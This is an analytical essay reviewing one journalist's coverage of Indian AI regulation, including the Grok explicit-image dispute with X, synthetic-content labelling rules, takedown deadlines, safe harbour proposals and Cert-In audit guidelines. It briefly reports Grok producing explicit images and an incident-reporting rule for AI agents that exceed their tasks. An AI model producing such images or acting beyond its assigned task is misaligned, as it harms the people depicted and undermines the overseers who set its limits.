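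The letter went to X's chief compliance officer in India, according to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. Aryan had covered the ministry's demand for such officers' details in 2021. He followed the Grok dispute for two weeks, and Business Standard lists these steps:

| Date | What Aryan reported | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | X must review Grok and report within 72 hours | The ministry's letter |
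| 5 January | X gets another 72 hours | The ministry, but no source visible |
| 7 January | The ministry is unhappy with X's reply and may ask for more | Officials |
| 10 January | The government is considering legal action against Grok | Officials |
| 11 January | X admits lapses, blocks 3,500 posts and removes 600 accounts | Officials describing X's response |
| 15 January | X stops Grok from creating explicit images, for all users | Apparently X |

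The length of the extension is uncertain. Telangana Today gave the new deadline as 5 pm on Wednesday 7 January, which is closer to 48 hours after the first one. X replied that day. Sources told the newspaper that the reply was neither defiant nor a sham but was "certainly not adequate", and that the ministry had already asked for more details. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* also reported a second notice. X had promised to punish users who made such images, but the ministry wanted to know what would stop Grok from producing them. Aryan's forecast of 7 January therefore proved correct almost immediately.

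His story of 10 January is harder to assess. Its summary compares Grok to "any other content-generating account on X", which the government could have barred. But if Grok were legally just another account, X could argue that safe harbour covers its posts, so the government would have a stronger case if it treated Grok as the company's own product. Storyboard18 also reported that officials were considering legal action, even though Grok's image generation was by then limited to paying users. It cited unnamed "reports", possibly including Aryan's, so this is weak confirmation. Business Standard's list of his stories for the rest of January has none about the government filing a case.

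The headline of 11 January presents X's admission as a fact. *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity; 3,500 Posts Blocked* (Sam, 2026) attributes both the admission and the figures to government sources. According to Telangana Today, X had made no official public statement about its 7 January submission. The headline should have included the attribution, because X might well have described its conduct differently from the ministry that had just threatened it. The figures don't show what share of the material X removed, because nobody gave a total.

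The last step probably came from X itself, since the summary's phrase "extra layer of protection" reads like a company announcement. The new limit came 13 days after the letter and restricted what Grok could produce, as the ministry had demanded.

### Labels for synthetic content

The ministry published a draft amendment to the IT Rules on AI-generated content on 22 October 2025, before the dispute over images. Aryan reported the same day that labels would become mandatory. By 13 November, according to the summary in Business Standard, platforms had told the ministry that the draft was vague, duplicative and "technologically unviable".

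Some of this complaint was reasonable. A company can easily label an image that its own tool has just made, but it is much harder to recognise a video made with someone else's tool. Detection software makes mistakes, and users can remove the hidden data that identifies a file's origin. But the platforms also had an obvious interest in making the job sound impossible.

The ministry published the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. According to the law firm AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), they apply to audio, images and video that seem authentic and that people could mistake for a real person or event. The definition does not include text, so Grok's swearing in 2025 would fall outside it.

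The platforms won a concession on the form of the label. The October draft required it to cover at least a tenth of an image or the first tenth of an audio clip, but the final rules require prominent labelling without those minimums. The platforms were less successful on detection. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content before it appears. Companies offering tools to make synthetic content must also take reasonable technical measures against unlawful uses, close to what the ministry asked of X in January.

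The ministry proposed stricter labels again in a draft published on 30 March 2026 and revised on 21 April. The draft would require a clearly visible label for the whole duration of the content. Consultation closed on 7 May, and AZB & Partners still listed the text as a draft on 1 July.

### Three hours to remove a post

The February rules also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after a government or court order from 36 hours to three. The limit is two hours for deepfakes, intimate images shared without consent and some other sensitive material. Aryan's headlines on the October draft are about labels, not faster removal.

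Just before the rules took effect, he reported a warning from Meta's Rob Sherman that companies would struggle to verify requests in time and might take down genuine content by accident, according to the summary in Business Standard. A week later, Aryan reported Vaishnaw's call for platforms to keep users safe and curb deepfakes.

An official argued for speed more directly in Aryan's November 2026 story on safe harbour, saying that with deepfakes and intimate images "time is of the essence". Speed clearly matters for a woman whose fake nude is circulating, because others may copy it before the platform deletes the original. The argument is less persuasive for a disputed political post, where a few more hours would give the platform time to check whether the order is lawful. The rules' time limits for the two cases differ by only an hour.

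The incentives support Sherman's concern. A platform that misses the deadline risks its safe harbour, while one that removes a lawful post usually has only an annoyed user to deal with. An exception came in July 2026, when the ministry summoned Meta executives after Facebook briefly withheld a video posted by the prime minister. Since November 2025, only senior officials and police officers have been able to send platforms notices about unlawful content, as Aryan reported on the day of the labelling draft. That makes a bogus request easier to spot, but it doesn't help a platform decide whether a genuine request is justified. Neither Sherman's warning nor Vaishnaw's appeal, as summarised, includes figures on wrongful removals or on how much harm faster removal prevents.

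### Two forecasts about platforms

On 24 March 2026 Aryan reported that the government was considering cutting the three-hour limit to one hour. According to the summary in Business Standard, the change would depend on consultation and on platforms' experience with the existing limit. Six days later the ministry published the draft with the stricter labels, but AZB & Partners' summary of it contains no one-hour limit. The limit was still three hours in July.

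A related story on 18 March reported that more ministries might get emergency powers to order removals. This change would require an amendment to the IT Act.

The November 2026 plan to end platforms' "blanket protection" was only under discussion when Aryan reported it and remains undecided. The Indian Express reported much the same plan, according to the Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. It said the government was considering keeping safe harbour only for internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging services. The similar accounts in two newspapers make it more likely that the talks were real, although both papers may have spoken to the same people.

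The newspapers differed more on the motive. In Business Standard, officials based their case on the role of algorithms, and one asked who would be responsible if an algorithm showed a child explicit content. The Indian Express also reported a concern within the establishment that algorithms had amplified opposition messages over official ones, and mentioned Instagram's role in student protests that July. Aryan's story gave only the official case, which is easier to defend in public. Readers needed the political background to judge whether the plan would protect children, restrain critics of the government, or both.

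The plan is also hard to reconcile with a recent Supreme Court order. On 15 October the court called the loss of safe harbour too drastic for routine breaches and too weak against persistent ones. It wanted proportionate penalties, including fines, with the loss of safe harbour as a last resort. Under the plan, a platform that ranks posts by algorithm would lose its blanket protection even if it had broken no rules. In August a parliamentary committee had pushed for tougher treatment of platforms, so the government has support for either approach.

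Aryan's story also covers a second proposal, which would let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes or intimate images of themselves. An official told him that most such removals currently require a police complaint or a court order, and Aryan doesn't challenge this claim in the story. It is doubtful, because the ministry had already told large platforms in a November 2023 advisory to act on victims' complaints about deepfakes. The official may have meant that platforms ignore such complaints, but that would be an enforcement problem, which a new right to complain wouldn't necessarily solve.

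### From "innovation first" to a possible AI law

In a story Aryan wrote on 5 November 2025, IT secretary Krishnan said the government's general position was to put enabling innovation first and legislate only when the need was clear. That day the ministry published its AI governance guidelines, which rely on principles and voluntary measures.

The Grok dispute soon tested this approach. On 11 January 2026 Aryan reported that experts wanted a law specific to AI, stronger safeguards and "conditional safe harbour". Safe harbour already has conditions, so they presumably wanted stricter ones. The dispute is mixed evidence for a new law. The ministry used its existing powers to get X to change Grok in under two weeks, but it did so by threatening to remove the company's legal protection. That would be a clumsy way to deal with every faulty chatbot, and smaller AI companies may not be platforms.

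Krishnan had changed his assessment by 3 July, when he said the ministry had used existing law to deal with AI, but "now probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Mulls Separate AI Regulation* (2026). This fits his earlier promise to legislate when necessary. He declined to give a timetable, so the article's opening claim that new laws are likely "soon" goes beyond what he said.

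In September Vaishnaw was still working with industry on how to regulate AI. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), an agency report not written by Aryan, also quotes ministry sources who saw no reason for India to pause its research. They said the concern was about frontier models, the most advanced ones, and "we are not at the frontier end of it". None of these remarks settles whether a law would regulate the models themselves or only how companies use them.

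### Incidents, audits and domestic models

On 24 January 2026, Aryan reported on a white paper from the government's principal scientific adviser that recommended a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups would report safety failures, security breaches and bias to it. Such a database could reveal a fault that recurs across several companies, even if each has seen it only once.

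The ministry has moved further on security incidents. In September, ministry sources said that companies already had to report when AI agents exceeded their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the requirements. The computer emergency response team, Cert-In, followed with guidelines, which Aryan covered on 4 November. According to Business Standard, the guidelines sort AI systems into four levels of risk, based partly on how independently a system makes decisions and how sensitive its data are. Audits would cover nine areas, including bias and whether people can explain a system's output, and companies would have to be able to trace training data, prompts and changes to the system.

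The headline of Aryan's story says Cert-In "calls for" audits, while the story itself repeatedly uses "must". The headline's wording is safer. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the guidelines don't give a legal basis, a starting date or a penalty. They do state that standards for high-risk and critical systems aren't relaxed for small firms and start-ups. Aryan's story also bases a company's risk level on the depth and frequency of its audits, which seems backwards, since risk would normally determine how thorough an audit has to be.

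In two interviews from March 2026, Aryan's interviewees differed on how much control AI needs. On 6 March, Ivana Bartoletti, who leads privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro, called India's use of soft guidelines pragmatic. On 15 March, the founders of AI Safety Connect warned that the rapid spread of AI applications was creating systemic risks. One of them, Nicolas Miailhe, wanted safeguards to keep up with the race to deploy language models. Neither view is surprising, since Wipro benefits from light rules and AI Safety Connect exists to raise such concerns. Still, Aryan reported a warning from outside government and the large technology companies, which he did less often in his data protection stories.

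The main risk presented in the 9 November story on domestic models is dependence on foreign companies. Besides the possible ban on foreign frontier models in critical departments, Business Standard reported that officials had asked defence bodies to consider models from the IndiaAI Mission. Some of these bodies are already building "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. This isolation prevents a foreign supplier from seeing the data or switching the model off remotely, which removes two of the best reasons for insisting on an Indian model. Hidden faults and the supply of future versions would still be concerns.

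When discussing government purchases, the officials claimed that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of leading models' capacity. This also contrasts with September, when ministry sources discussing a pause had said that India was not at the frontier. Both statements could be true, but each suited the argument officials were making at the time.

### His explainers

Aryan's own voice is clearer in his explainers, where he has more room for description than in news reports. In *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*, Aryan (2025) writes that Grok "waded into the dark underbelly of the Indian internet" after an exchange that began harmlessly. This description is his own, and it is rather forgiving of the user, who swore first. According to the line under the headline, chatbots need training that is sensitive to cultural nuances. But a photo caption attributes nearly the same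 opinion to experts, and editors often write both captions and the lines under headlines, so this opinion can't safely be attributed to Aryan.

His explainer of 4 January 2026 was about where AI would be useful that year. According to its summary, the question "is no longer what AI can do" but where it will realistically deliver value. This makes sense for a company deciding what to buy, but it was an odd general claim to publish two days after Aryan had reported on what Grok could do with a simple prompt.

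A more recent piece, from 22 November 2026, has "As AI risks mount" in its headline, but Business Standard's summary is about cybersecurity budgets, the rising cost of running AI models and dependence on a single supplier. These are business risks, so they don't show how worried Aryan is about AI in general.
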